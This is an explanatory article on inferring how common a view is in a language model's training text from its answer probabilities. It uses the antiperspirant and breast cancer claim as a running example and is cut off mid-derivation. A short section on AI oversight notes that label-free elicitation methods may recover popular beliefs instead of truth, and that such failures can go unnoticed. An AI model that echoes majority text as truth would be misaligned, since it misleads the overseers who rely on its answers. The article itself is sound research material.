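# Estimating how common a view is in training text from a language model's answer probabilities

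## What is being estimated, and why anyone wants it

Given the opening of a sentence, a language model assigns a probability to each way the sentence might continue. It learns these probabilities from an enormous amount of human writing, so they might indicate how common a view is in that writing. For example, if a model gives 70% to one answer to a question and 30% to a rival answer, perhaps about 70% of the training text that takes a side on the question gave the first answer. If this inference holds, researchers could easily estimate how common a view is in a body of text that is too large to read or that its owner keeps private.

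Whether this works is an empirical question. It is also an ambiguous one, because "how common is this view?" can mean several things, and the answers can differ widely.

### Models and their training text

Models process text in tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word splits into several. During pretraining, a program runs the model over a large collection of text, called the pretraining corpus. At each position, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next, and the program then adjusts the model to slightly raise the probability of the token that did. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025), a study of medical claims in training text, gives the sizes of three open corpora: 0.15 trillion tokens for C4, 1.2 trillion for RedPajama and 2.3 trillion for Dolma.

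A model at this stage, called a base model, has no settled habit of answering questions. After "Do antiperspirants cause breast cancer?" it may produce an answer or five more questions, as if from an FAQ page, since both follow such questions on the web. But it always assigns probabilities to the next token. Suppose the text so far ends with "The answer is", and the model gives 0.24 to "yes", 0.36 to "no" and the remaining 0.40 to everything else (these numbers are invented). Between the two answers alone, "yes" has 0.24/0.60, or 40%. That 40% is a prevalence estimate, which is an estimate of how common a view is in the corpus, based on the model's behaviour rather than a count of the corpus itself.

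Developers make the chatbots that most people use by training a base model further after pretraining. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests and good replies, and preference training pushes it towards replies that human raters like, or that a second model built to imitate the raters scores highly. The amount of further training is modest next to pretraining. The chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 went through nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million pieces of preference feedback, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture that next-word prediction does more to shape a model's basic nature because that phase lasts so much longer. Even so, training a model to give careful medical answers can greatly change its probability of "yes" while the pretraining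 corpus stays the same, which is why it is better to work with base models where they are available.

### The unit changes the answer

Textual prevalence is the share of the relevant text in a corpus that asserts a given view. Measuring it requires choosing what to count.

A toy corpus contains one long article and ten short posts. The article is 6,000 tokens long and asserts a claim in four separate passages. Each post is 150 tokens long and rejects the claim once.

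| | Documents | Passages taking a side | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long article (supports) | 1 | 4 | 6,000 |
| Ten short posts (reject) | 10 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Share supporting the claim | 9% | 29% | 80% |

The claim is a fringe view when counted by document and the dominant one when counted by token. Most of the article's 6,000 tokens have nothing to do with whether the claim is true, and a paragraph on the history of soap probably doesn't make "yes" more likely. The token count in the last column therefore isn't clearly the right measure, even though models train token by token. The passage count seems closer to what a model could learn from, but it takes the most work to produce. In practice most researchers count documents, and "43% of the text" usually means 43% of documents.

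### Text, people and truth

The claim that antiperspirants cause breast cancer is a good running example because there are figures for how often people write it, how many believe it and how well the evidence supports it.

Jia and colleagues collected the documents in each corpus that contain both keywords, took up to 100 in which the two appear within 200 characters of each other, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them into supporting, opposing and unclear. Of the documents that took a side, 43% supported the claim in Dolma, 54% in C4 and 47% in RedPajama. "About half" is a fair summary of all three, because the gaps between them are too small to read much into. With at most 100 documents in the sample, the Dolma figure has a margin of error of at least ten points either way, before any mistakes by the classifier. The counts are also small for a corpus of over two trillion tokens. Jia and colleagues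 estimate about 1,800 supporting documents in Dolma, which implies about 2,400 opposing ones.

People are much less divided. In an American Cancer Society telephone survey of nearly 1,000 US adults, published in 2007, about one in seven said that personal hygiene products such as shampoo, deodorant and antiperspirants can cause cancer. (Live Science's *12 Common Cancer Myths Debunked* gives 13.7%, and Medical Xpress' *Survey finds many Americans believe unsubstantiated claims about cancer* (2007) gives 14.7%.) Another 15.3% did not know. Excluding them, as the document count excludes unclear pages, raises the share of believers to about 16%. The comparison is imperfect because the survey is nearly twenty years old and its question covers more products and all cancers. But a broader claim should attract more agreement, so the difference in wording probably makes the gap between 16% and "about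 half" look smaller than it is.

The share of people who hold a view also depends on which people are asked, so speaking of "the" share can mislead. In *Breast Cancer Awareness and Screening Predictors in Young Saudi Women*, 50.7% of participants either agreed that regular use of aluminium-containing deodorants is a risk factor or were neutral. Because that figure includes neutral participants, it does not show that half of them believe the claim.

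The American Cancer Society's *Antiperspirants and Breast Cancer Risk*, revised in June 2026, reports very little scientific evidence that antiperspirants cause breast cancer. A study of around 800 women with breast cancer and a similar number without it found no link to antiperspirants, deodorants or underarm shaving. A later study found a possible increase in risk only among women who had used antiperspirant several times a day from before the age of 30, and its design cannot establish a cause. No major health organization has found conclusive evidence of a link. The claim is therefore unsupported, which is a little weaker than refuted, but "no good evidence of a link" is still the right answer to a test question that asks what the evidence shows.

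So roughly half of the documents that take a side endorse a claim that the evidence does not support and that about one in seven surveyed Americans accepts. People who think antiperspirants are harmless seldom write about them, while shops selling "natural" deodorant have a commercial incentive to say they are harmful. Across the twelve disputed medical claims that Jia and colleagues examined, the supporting documents in Dolma came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research. Writers are not a random sample of the population, prolific writers are even less representative, and a crawler that copies the same page five times counts its author's view five times.

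A model that put 45% on "yes" would therefore be a good measure of how common the view is in the corpus, but a very poor measure of public opinion and a poor source of medical advice.

### Why not count the text directly?

Outsiders cannot count how often a view appears in the training text of many models, because developers often do not publish their corpora. For example, Jia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and list the training data for all three as "unknown". An outsider can instead count a public corpus and hope that the private one resembles it, or try to estimate the frequency from the model.

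In open corpora, existing tools can find every document containing a given word, even across terabytes, but they can't tell which view a document expresses. "Antiperspirants cause breast cancer" and "there is no evidence that antiperspirants cause breast cancer" use nearly the same words. Jia and colleagues found it very common for pages to contain both keywords without connecting them, so they required the words to appear close together. That filter misses pages that say "deodorant" throughout. Someone then has to read the remaining documents, or pay to have a model classify them, and a substantial fraction are junk such as long lists of terms, often near-copies of one another.

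This is manageable for twelve claims, but a benchmark with 817 questions would need 817 well-chosen sets of keywords and, at 100 documents each, up to 81,700 classifications for every corpus. A search index can also go offline, as RedPajama's did while Jia and colleagues were still working. By contrast, getting the probabilities of two answers from a base model takes about a second.

### The use in AI oversight

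Researchers need such figures when they want true answers from models on questions that no human can check. Label-free methods try to get these answers without any human-provided correct answers. One of them, Internal Coherence Maximization, proposed by Wen and colleagues, searches for a set of true/false labels that do not contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. Common human beliefs are also fairly coherent in this way, so the method may find them instead of the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists "human beliefs" among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth. A high score on questions where the usual answer is correct does not show whether a method has found the truth or the usual answer, so testing this requires questions on which the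 two differ. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same researchers warn that failures may go unnoticed, since these methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to check against.

Building such a test requires knowing which answer dominated the text, and intuition is unreliable here. The usual choice is *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions on which models' false answers often mimic popular misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) says these falsehoods appear frequently in training data, but no count supports that assumption. Such assumptions can be wrong. In the running example, the documents split about evenly on antiperspirants and most surveyed Americans reject the claim, even though it looks like a popular myth. The question would therefore do little to separate a truth-finding method from one that echoes the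 majority. Magnet therapy for arthritis would work better because, of the documents taking a side, 66% in Dolma, 95% in C4 and 54% in RedPajama endorse it. The idea that people use only 10% of their brains is harder to classify. Live Science's *Busted! Most in US Believe Brain Disease Myths* reports a poll in which 65% of Americans agreed with it, but a poll cannot show whether web pages repeat the myth more often than they debunk it. A reliable prevalence estimate would let researchers sort hundreds of questions like this one by which answer is more common in the text.

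### The hypothesis

Frequency matching is the hypothesis that a model gives rival answers probabilities equal to their shares in the training text. In the running example, it predicts that a base model pretrained on Dolma will split its probability between "yes" and "no" at about 43 to 57, if documents are the right unit to count. If the split were 5 to 95, the hypothesis would be wrong for that question, even though the model favored the more common answer.

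Weaker versions of the claim are more likely to hold and could still be useful. A model might exaggerate every majority but still rank questions correctly, putting more probability on "yes" when more of the text supports it. For picking test questions, the estimate would only need to fall on the correct side of 50%.

The hypothesis comes from how language models are trained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a base model as learning the distribution of language in a large corpus, and that distribution includes how common each view is. But the model's probabilities depend on the text that comes before. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives this as the reason that the popular description of a model as "the average of the internet" is mistaken. A prompt that reads like a wellness blog should bring out the proportions found on wellness blogs, and one that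 reads like a medical encyclopedia should bring out different ones. Any prevalence estimate therefore applies to the kind of text the prompt resembles, which may be narrower than the researcher intended.

There is decent evidence that the frequency of text affects a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the task. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher, a task with exactly one right answer. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. This shows a bias towards common text, but not that the bias is proportional to frequency, as frequency matching requires. Some theoretical work assumes the link between the two. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses corpus counts in place of the model's underlying probabilities, which is reasonable for its purpose but doesn't test whether they agree.

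Several kinds of evidence do bear on it:

- The mathematics of next-token training shows what a model that fitted its corpus perfectly would do.
- In controlled experiments, researchers write the training text themselves, with 70% of documents giving one answer, say, and then look at the probabilities that come out. The true share is certain, but the text is artificial.
- Counts from open corpora such as Dolma can stand beside the answers of models pretrained on them. Here the text is real and the count is rough.
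- Rewording a question, or swapping the order of its answers, leaves the corpus exactly as it was. If a harmless change of this sort moves the estimate by thirty points, most of that movement is error.
- Comparing one model before and after instruction tuning and preference training shows how far the later stages shift the estimate.
- Opinion surveys and questions with known answers are plentiful, but they measure people and truth. They can support a claim about text only with some further reason to think that the text agrees with them, and for antiperspirants it does not.

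## How the estimate is computed

A language model gives probabilities to strings of tokens, but a prevalence estimate needs the probability of a view, and one view can take many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, get from strings to views with a sum. The probability of a view, given a prompt, is the total probability of every string that expresses it:

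$$P(\text{view} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{z \text{ expresses the view}} P(z \mid \text{prompt})$$

For two rival views A and B, the prevalence estimate is A's part of their combined probability:

$$\text{estimate for A} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

There are far too many possible strings to add up the probabilities of every one. Researchers can instead write down a few answers and compute the probability of each one exactly (scored answers), or generate many answers and count how many express each view (sampled answers).

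### Scored answers

1. Write a prompt that stops where an answer would begin, and at least one answer for each view.
2. Run the model over the prompt and the answer together, and read off the probability of each answer token given everything before it.
3. Add the logarithms of those probabilities. The total is the answer's log-probability.
4. Exponentiate the total to turn it back into a probability, and divide by the sum for all the rival answers.

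For an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_k$ after a prompt $x$, the calculation in steps 2 and 3 is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Programs work with logarithms because a product of many small numbers soon rounds to zero.

With one-token answers, the antiperspirant example needs only the final division: 0.24 for "yes" and 0.36 for "no" give 40%. (All model probabilities for this example are invented.)

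Even for a yes-or-no question, the probabilities of several tokens must be added together, because "yes", "Yes" and "YES" are different tokens. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting survey answers from instruction-tuned models. When they used token probabilities, they added up those of all tokens that pointed to the same option, such as "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. They also note that OpenAI's interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so it may return none for an unlikely answer.

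### Why long answers score lower

Whole-sentence answers look more natural than a bare "yes" or "no", but they can reverse the result:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, they do" | 0.24, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50 | −3.73 | 0.024 |
| "No, there is no evidence" | 0.36, 0.50, 0.30, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | −4.57 | 0.010 |

The comma counts as a token. The estimate for "yes" is now 0.024/0.034, or about 70%, although the model still gives "no" a higher probability as the first word. This is because the "no" answer has two more tokens, and each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one.

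Small differences in length also affect the estimate. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on equal numbers of true and false solutions, with the false ones 0.58 tokens shorter on average. The true solutions' share was slightly under 50%, and moved closer to 50% when the comparison included only solutions of equal length.

A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In the table, this gives averages of −0.93 and −0.76, or 0.39 and 0.47 after exponentiating, and "yes" falls to 46%. However, 0.39 and 0.47 are not probabilities. Such scores add up to far more than one over all possible strings, so the 46% is not a share of probability. Filler words also inflate the scores. For example, "is" is almost certain after "there", so it raises the average even though it has no bearing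 on whether antiperspirants cause cancer.

Length normalisation became standard because it often helps to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests, which is a different goal from estimating prevalence. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found that it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 58% to 77% on a test of plausible continuations, but lowered it from 74% to 67% on easy science questions. For a prevalence estimate, using short answers with the same number of tokens is safer.

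### One view, many wordings

The model correctly gives "No, there is no evidence" a low probability. That exact string is rarer than "no" because people who reject the claim phrase the rejection in many ways. Different wordings of one idea split a fixed amount of probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface form competition.

The paper's main example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" as the correct option and "puddle" among the wrong ones. The model gives much of the probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. GPT-3 also ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the correct option is written "U.S. of A." Even a small change to an answer can greatly alter its probability. As a reason for a bar closing, "it was 3:30AM" is about 55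 times less likely than "it was 3 AM", with log-probabilities of about −20 and −16 respectively.

A prevalence estimate can be too low for a view that is worded in several ways. Suppose a corpus is evenly split between a true answer, which always has the same wording, and a false view with five equally common wordings. A model that reproduced the corpus perfectly would give 0.5 to the true answer and 0.1 to each false wording. If a researcher compares the true answer with only one of the false wordings, the estimated prevalence of the true answer is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, instead of 50%.

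More generally, if the true answer has a share $p$ of the text and the false view has $N$ equally common wordings, the pairwise estimate is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/N} = \frac{Np}{Np + 1 - p}$$

In a pairwise test with $N$ false wordings, the true answer's probability is above one half whenever its share of the text, $p$, is above $1/(N+1)$. With five false wordings, that threshold is about 17%. A pairwise test can therefore seem to show that a model favours the truth when the model is only reproducing a corpus in which most answers are false. This matters for any research on truthfulness, because a correct answer often has one standard form while errors vary.

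The repair is to add up all the wordings on both sides before dividing:

$$\text{estimate for A} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)}{\sum_i P(a_i) + \sum_j P(b_j)}$$

In the example, the summed share is 0.5/(0.5 + 5 × 0.1), or 50%. Krestnikov uses this share in training experiments and found that pairwise measures overstated the true answer's lead three- to fourfold.

Krestnikov could list every false wording because a computer program had generated them. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that a complete list is rarely available for ordinary language. Leaving a wording off the list lowers the estimate for the view it expresses. In the running example, this probably lowers the estimate for "no" the most, since cautious writers prefer "studies have not found a link" to a flat denial.

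Adding the probabilities of different wordings can also count the same probability twice. The probability of "yes" as the next token already covers every answer that begins with "yes", including "yes, they do", so a sum must not contain both. A one-word answer therefore covers thousands of longer ones without the researcher having to score each separately, but some of them, such as "yes, that is a common myth", reject the view. To score only the complete answer "yes", the researcher has to include whatever ends it, such as a full stop or a line break.

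### Checking the leftover probability

Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a check that doesn't require a list of alternative wordings. They add up the probabilities of the listed answers and subtract the total from 1. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, missing wordings can't change which answer ranks first. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20. Even if the whole remainder belonged to "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first.

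The antiperspirant example fails this check because the leftover is 0.40 and the gap is only 0.12. The share for "yes" would be 24% if all of the leftover expressed "no" and 64% if it all expressed "yes", so the estimate of 40% is compatible with a majority on either side. A prevalence estimate needs a stricter standard than a multiple-choice test because the size of the share matters, as well as which answer is more probable. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should publish the leftover with it.

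Part of the leftover probability may belong to a third view, such as "only with heavy use". Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, point out that dividing by the total for a closed list inflates the probability of everything on the list. They ask models to state probabilities in words, and get better figures by adding an "other" category. A prevalence estimate divides this way deliberately, because the goal is one side's share of the text that takes either of two sides. The result is misleading if a reader takes "40% yes" to mean that the other 60% of all answers are "no".

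Holtzman and colleagues propose a different correction. They divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral fragment such as "the answer is:". Rare wordings are unlikely in both places, so their rarity mostly cancels out. On multiple-choice tests, this method was the best or tied for best on most datasets at every model size. But this ratio measures how much the question raises the answer's probability. It can exceed one, and Wiegreffe and colleagues note that it gives lower scores to answers that fit many questions, so it is a poor estimate of how common a view is.

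### Reading only the option letters

Another way to avoid competing wordings is to list the options in the prompt as A, B and C, end the prompt with "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of the letters. Each view then corresponds to a single token. When Wiegreffe and colleagues included one worked example in this format, all six models they tried assigned nearly all the probability to the listed letters.

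A small leftover probability is less reassuring when the prompt lists the answers, because the list mostly teaches the model the format. On a broad exam benchmark, models put an average of 67% of the probability on the listed answers even when the prompt left out the question. Two of the three base models were most accurate when the prompt did not list the answers. Lettered answers may also bias a prevalence estimate, because they resemble an exam paper, and text of that kind may favour the official answer more than the rest of the web does.

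The most probable first letter can also differ from the option given in the full written answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two by putting 414 survey questions to six instruction-tuned models, ten times each with the options shuffled. They differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, with 7 billion parameters, and in 13% for the largest, with 70 billion. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, and the prompt caused some of the rest. When the prompt contained a sample question with "Answer: C", the largest model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time.

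Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that reading a model's answer from its first token can fail. The reply may open with a token that is not an option, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with an option letter that is used as a word, as in "A possible answer could be C". They fix this by starting the reply with a set phrase, such as "The correct option is:", and reading the letter after it. This raised the average accuracy of eight tuned models by 2 to 26 points.

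Even with this fix, a model's answer can still depend on the format or order of the options. Ahnert and colleagues also tried a fixed phrase, and checked whether models gave the same answer when the format or order changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their largest models scored 0.32, compared with 0.74 when the models had to write out a valid option in a fixed format.

All of this evidence on mismatch comes from tuned models. For base models, *Look at the Text* (2024) calls ranking the options by log-probability appropriate, because their free completions were hard to interpret. A base model does not tend to open with "Sure", and a prompt that ends in "The answer is" already supplies the fixed phrase. But a base model can still follow "Answer:" with "A recent study found", and the estimate then counts the probability of the article "A" towards option A.

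### Sampled answers

Sampling avoids the need to list every wording of a view. If the model generates whole answers according to their probabilities, each wording appears about as often as its probability predicts, so the share of answers that express the view estimates the combined probability of all its wordings.

1. Generate $n$ answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, with no tokens excluded. Cut each answer off at a natural end, since a base model may otherwise carry on to the next question.
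2. Sort each answer into "supports", "rejects" or "unclear", by hand or with a classifier.
3. Discard the unclear answers.
4. Divide the number of supporting answers by the number that remain.

$$\text{estimate for A} = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, use this procedure to recover facts about a training set, such as the share of female patients in a collection of medical conversations. They draw 2,000 samples for each of three prompts, have GPT-4o label them, and average the three results. Generation is slower than scoring, but they report two to five hours for 100,000 outputs on one graphics card, so 2,000 would take a few minutes. Sampling also works when a company lets outsiders see a model's text but not its probabilities.

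For antiperspirants, 2,000 samples from the invented model might look like this:

| Sampled answer | Number | View |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "yes" | 480 | Supports |
| "They can", "Probably" | 20 | Supports |
| Begins with "no" | 720 | Rejects |
| "There is no evidence", "That is a myth" | 180 | Rejects |
| "It depends", a new question, off topic | 600 | Unclear |

The estimate is 500/1,400, or 36%, compared with 40% from scoring the single words. The difference comes from the 180 rejections that do not begin with "no". In the samples, the leftover 0.40 of probability consisted mostly of answers that took no side, and it included more denials than endorsements. A researcher could now combine the two methods by scoring the newly found wordings exactly.

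Scoring gives the same number every time for a given prompt, whereas sampling adds random error. The standard error of a share $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ counts only the answers that remain after discarding. At $p$ = 0.7 it is 4.6 points for 100 answers and 1.0 point for 2,000. The estimate will be within two standard errors about 95% of the time, and halving the error takes four times as many answers. In the antiperspirant example, with 1,400 usable answers, the standard error is 1.3 points.

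Nakkiran and colleagues draw only 50 answers per question, which gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points at $p$ = 0.7. Fifty answers are enough for their study, which averages over thousands of questions, but too few for a precise estimate on a single question.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two one-token answers have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the share of the first becomes

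$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A 70/30 split stays at 70/30 only when $T$ = 1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the majority answer and the minority disappears. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on a version of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned on conversations in which 70% of the patients were female:

| Temperature | Share from the formula | Share measured by Huang and colleagues |
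|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 87% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 65% |
| 3.5 | 56% | 69% |

The formula works well except at a temperature of 3.5. A temperature that high probably garbles the text, and the answers a classifier can still sort may be unrepresentative.

Under the formula, temperature should not change an even split. Yet when half of the patients were female, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the measured share from 52% to 45%. One likely reason is that temperature acts on tokens, not on views. In the earlier example, one true wording has probability 0.5 and five false ones have 0.1 each. If every wording is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability. The true answer then has a weight of 0.25 and the false view 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, a ratio of 5 to 1, which is the same as the original ratio between the true wording and a single false one. Sampling at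 a low temperature therefore brings back the distortion that sampling was supposed to avoid.

Leaving out unlikely tokens has a similar effect. A common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90% of the probability. If "no" has 95% and "yes" has 5%, this setting removes "yes", so it never appears however many samples are drawn.

### Errors in sorting the answers

A person or a program has to decide which view each sampled answer expresses, and simple methods do this badly. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of matching written answers to survey options. Searching for the option's text was right 55% of the time. A general-purpose model was right 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. The same model reached 96% after training on 80 hand-labelled answers and 99% after training on 1,000. Results also depend on the task. Huang and colleagues found that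 people agreed with GPT-4o on the sex of all 100 patients but on 97% of 200 medical topics.

Errors in the two directions cancel out only by luck. Let $q_1$ be the share of supporting answers that the classifier labels correctly, and $q_0$ the share of rejecting answers that it labels correctly. If the true share of support is $\theta$, then the observed share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is

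$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978 that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for work with AI classifiers:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose we check the antiperspirant answers by hand and find that the classifier correctly labels 95% of the supporting answers but only 85% of the rejecting ones, perhaps because it mislabels answers like "no, but some doctors worry about aluminium". The corrected estimate is (0.357 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80, or 26% instead of 36%. This correction is far larger than the sampling error, so a few hours of checking labels may improve the estimate more than another 10,000 samples would.

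A poor classifier makes the denominator small, and according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction then becomes unstable. With accuracies of 60% and 55%, for example, the denominator is 0.15, so a 2-point error in the observed share becomes a 13-point error in the corrected share.

Rare views are even harder to estimate, because false positives can outnumber true positives. If 2% of answers support a claim and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the others, the observed share is close to 5%, more than double the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false positives are the dominant error whenever the content being counted is rare. It also cautions against taking error rates from a convenient test set, which may be easier to classify than the real material. The hand-checked answers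 should be drawn at random from the same samples that produced the estimate.

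## Theory: when next-token training should reproduce the frequency of views

During pretraining, a model's loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next, not on whether the text is true. If the same context occurs many times with different continuations, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions in which those continuations occur. This theorem is the whole theoretical case for frequency matching. It assumes a perfect model and a recurring context, but researchers work with imperfect models, and their prompts may never have appeared in the training text.

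### The derivation for one context

Suppose the context "Do antiperspirants cause breast cancer? The answer is" occurs 100 times in a corpus, followed by "yes" 43 times and "no" 57 times. At each occurrence the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the model gives $q$ to "yes" and $1-q$ to "no", its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.43 \log q - 0.57 \log (1-q)$$

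Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.43/q = 0.57/(1-q)$, which holds only at $q = 0.43$. Any other value costs more (natural logarithms):

| Probability of "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.317 |
| 30% | 0.721 |
| 43% | 0.683 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 95% | 1.730 |

The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. If $p$ is the distribution of what follows the context in the text and $q$ is the model's distribution, the average loss, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) shows in a few lines:

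$$-\sum_z p(z) \log q(z) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first part, the entropy, depends only on the text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between $q$ and $p$, and is zero only when they are equal. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) describes a corpus as a collection of distinct contexts, each with its own frequency and its own distribution of next tokens. If the model can adjust its predictions for each context separately, the total loss is lowest when they match the text's distribution in every context. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proves the equivalent result for recommender systems, which predict a shopper's next product the way a language model predicts the next token.

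Matching single tokens is enough to match whole views, because a view's probability is built entirely from token probabilities.

The table also shows that training only weakly enforces the exact figure. A model that gives 5% to "yes" has nearly double the minimum loss, but one that gives 50% has a loss only 0.010 above the minimum. Near the minimum, an error of $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon^2 / 2p(1-p)$ to the loss, so halving the error removes three quarters of the excess loss. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a roughly correct split on a well-covered topic, but rather less reason to trust the last few percentage points.

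### Capacity, data and familiar contexts

The derivation assumes that a model's probabilities for each context can be set independently, but real models are far too small for that. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can fit arbitrary next-token distributions exactly for at most $k/(\omega - 1)$ contexts. With 8 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens, that is about 62,500 contexts, while a large corpus has trillions of positions, most with a unique context. A model therefore can't store a separate set of probabilities for every context. What it learns in one context affects its probabilities in others, which can move them away from the proportions in the training text. The limit doesn't show that models fit real text badly, because real text is much more regular than arbitrary distributions.

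In Krestnikov's training experiments, correct and wrong solutions appeared equally often, but the models tended to give the correct ones higher probability. This is presumably because the same rules of arithmetic help to predict every correct solution, while each random error has to be learned separately. When the wrong solutions followed coherent false rules instead, the difference disappeared in the main corpora. Views that fit a wider pattern may therefore get more probability than their frequency in the training text would justify, whether or not they are true.

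Model architecture could also exaggerate majorities. Han and colleagues argue mathematically that the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier item gets in a prediction, can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in what a recommender shows. They did not measure language models, so I would treat their analysis only as a reason to check for exaggerated majorities there.

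A smaller distortion affects views that are almost absent from the text. Most tokens never follow a given context, but a model can give them a probability of exactly zero only if its internal scores become infinite. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) notes that training can approach the minimum loss but never reach it with finite scores. Some probability therefore always remains on answers that nobody wrote. This hardly matters for a view with a 43% share, but the leftover probability could be larger than the share of a view at 0.01%.

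The derivation also needs enough text. A prompt that a researcher wrote this morning probably occurs nowhere in the corpus, and a context that occurs once has a split of 100 to 0 whichever answer follows it. For such contexts, the useful target is the wider distribution of writing from which the corpus is sampled, and a model can learn that distribution only as well as the corpus covers the topic. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate close to the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in training, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. The model's answers about such a birthday vary even though the corpus gives only one date. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for these errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. This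 is reassuring for questions about antiperspirants, because Dolma contains thousands of relevant documents.

When a model has learned little about a specific question, its response can instead reflect how common each answer is in general. For example, McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, which is a much more common number in text. Similarly, if "yes" is the more common answer to questions in general, a yes-or-no estimate for an obscure topic may lean towards "yes" for reasons unrelated to the topic.

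Finally, the prompt has to resemble contexts in the corpus, because the training loss doesn't directly constrain the model's predictions in contexts that never appear there. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as an example of a question that may be rare enough in training text to cause errors. Even when a question is natural, the text that follows it can be a narrow sample of the text about its topic. Jia and colleagues' count of supporting documents includes shop pages that assert that aluminium is dangerous without ever posing the question. Pages with "Do antiperspirants cause breast cancer?" as a heading are probably more often health charities' FAQs, which answer no. A perfect model of Dolma could therefore give "yes" a probability well under 43% after that question and still correctly predict the text that follows it.

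### A prompt selects a kind of source

This gap between the topic and the prompt is the main weakness in the theory, and it would remain with unlimited capacity and data. Text comes from different kinds of source, and a prompt carries information about which kind it came from. If, within each kind of source, the wording of the prompt has no further bearing on the view, the probability of an answer is

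$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{sources}} P(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{source})$$

Suppose that 90% of the text on a topic is forum posts, of which 80% assert a view, and 10% is textbooks, of which 20% do. The textual prevalence of the view is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

Now suppose the prompt is formal, so that text with this opening comes from a textbook 70% of the time. The model should answer

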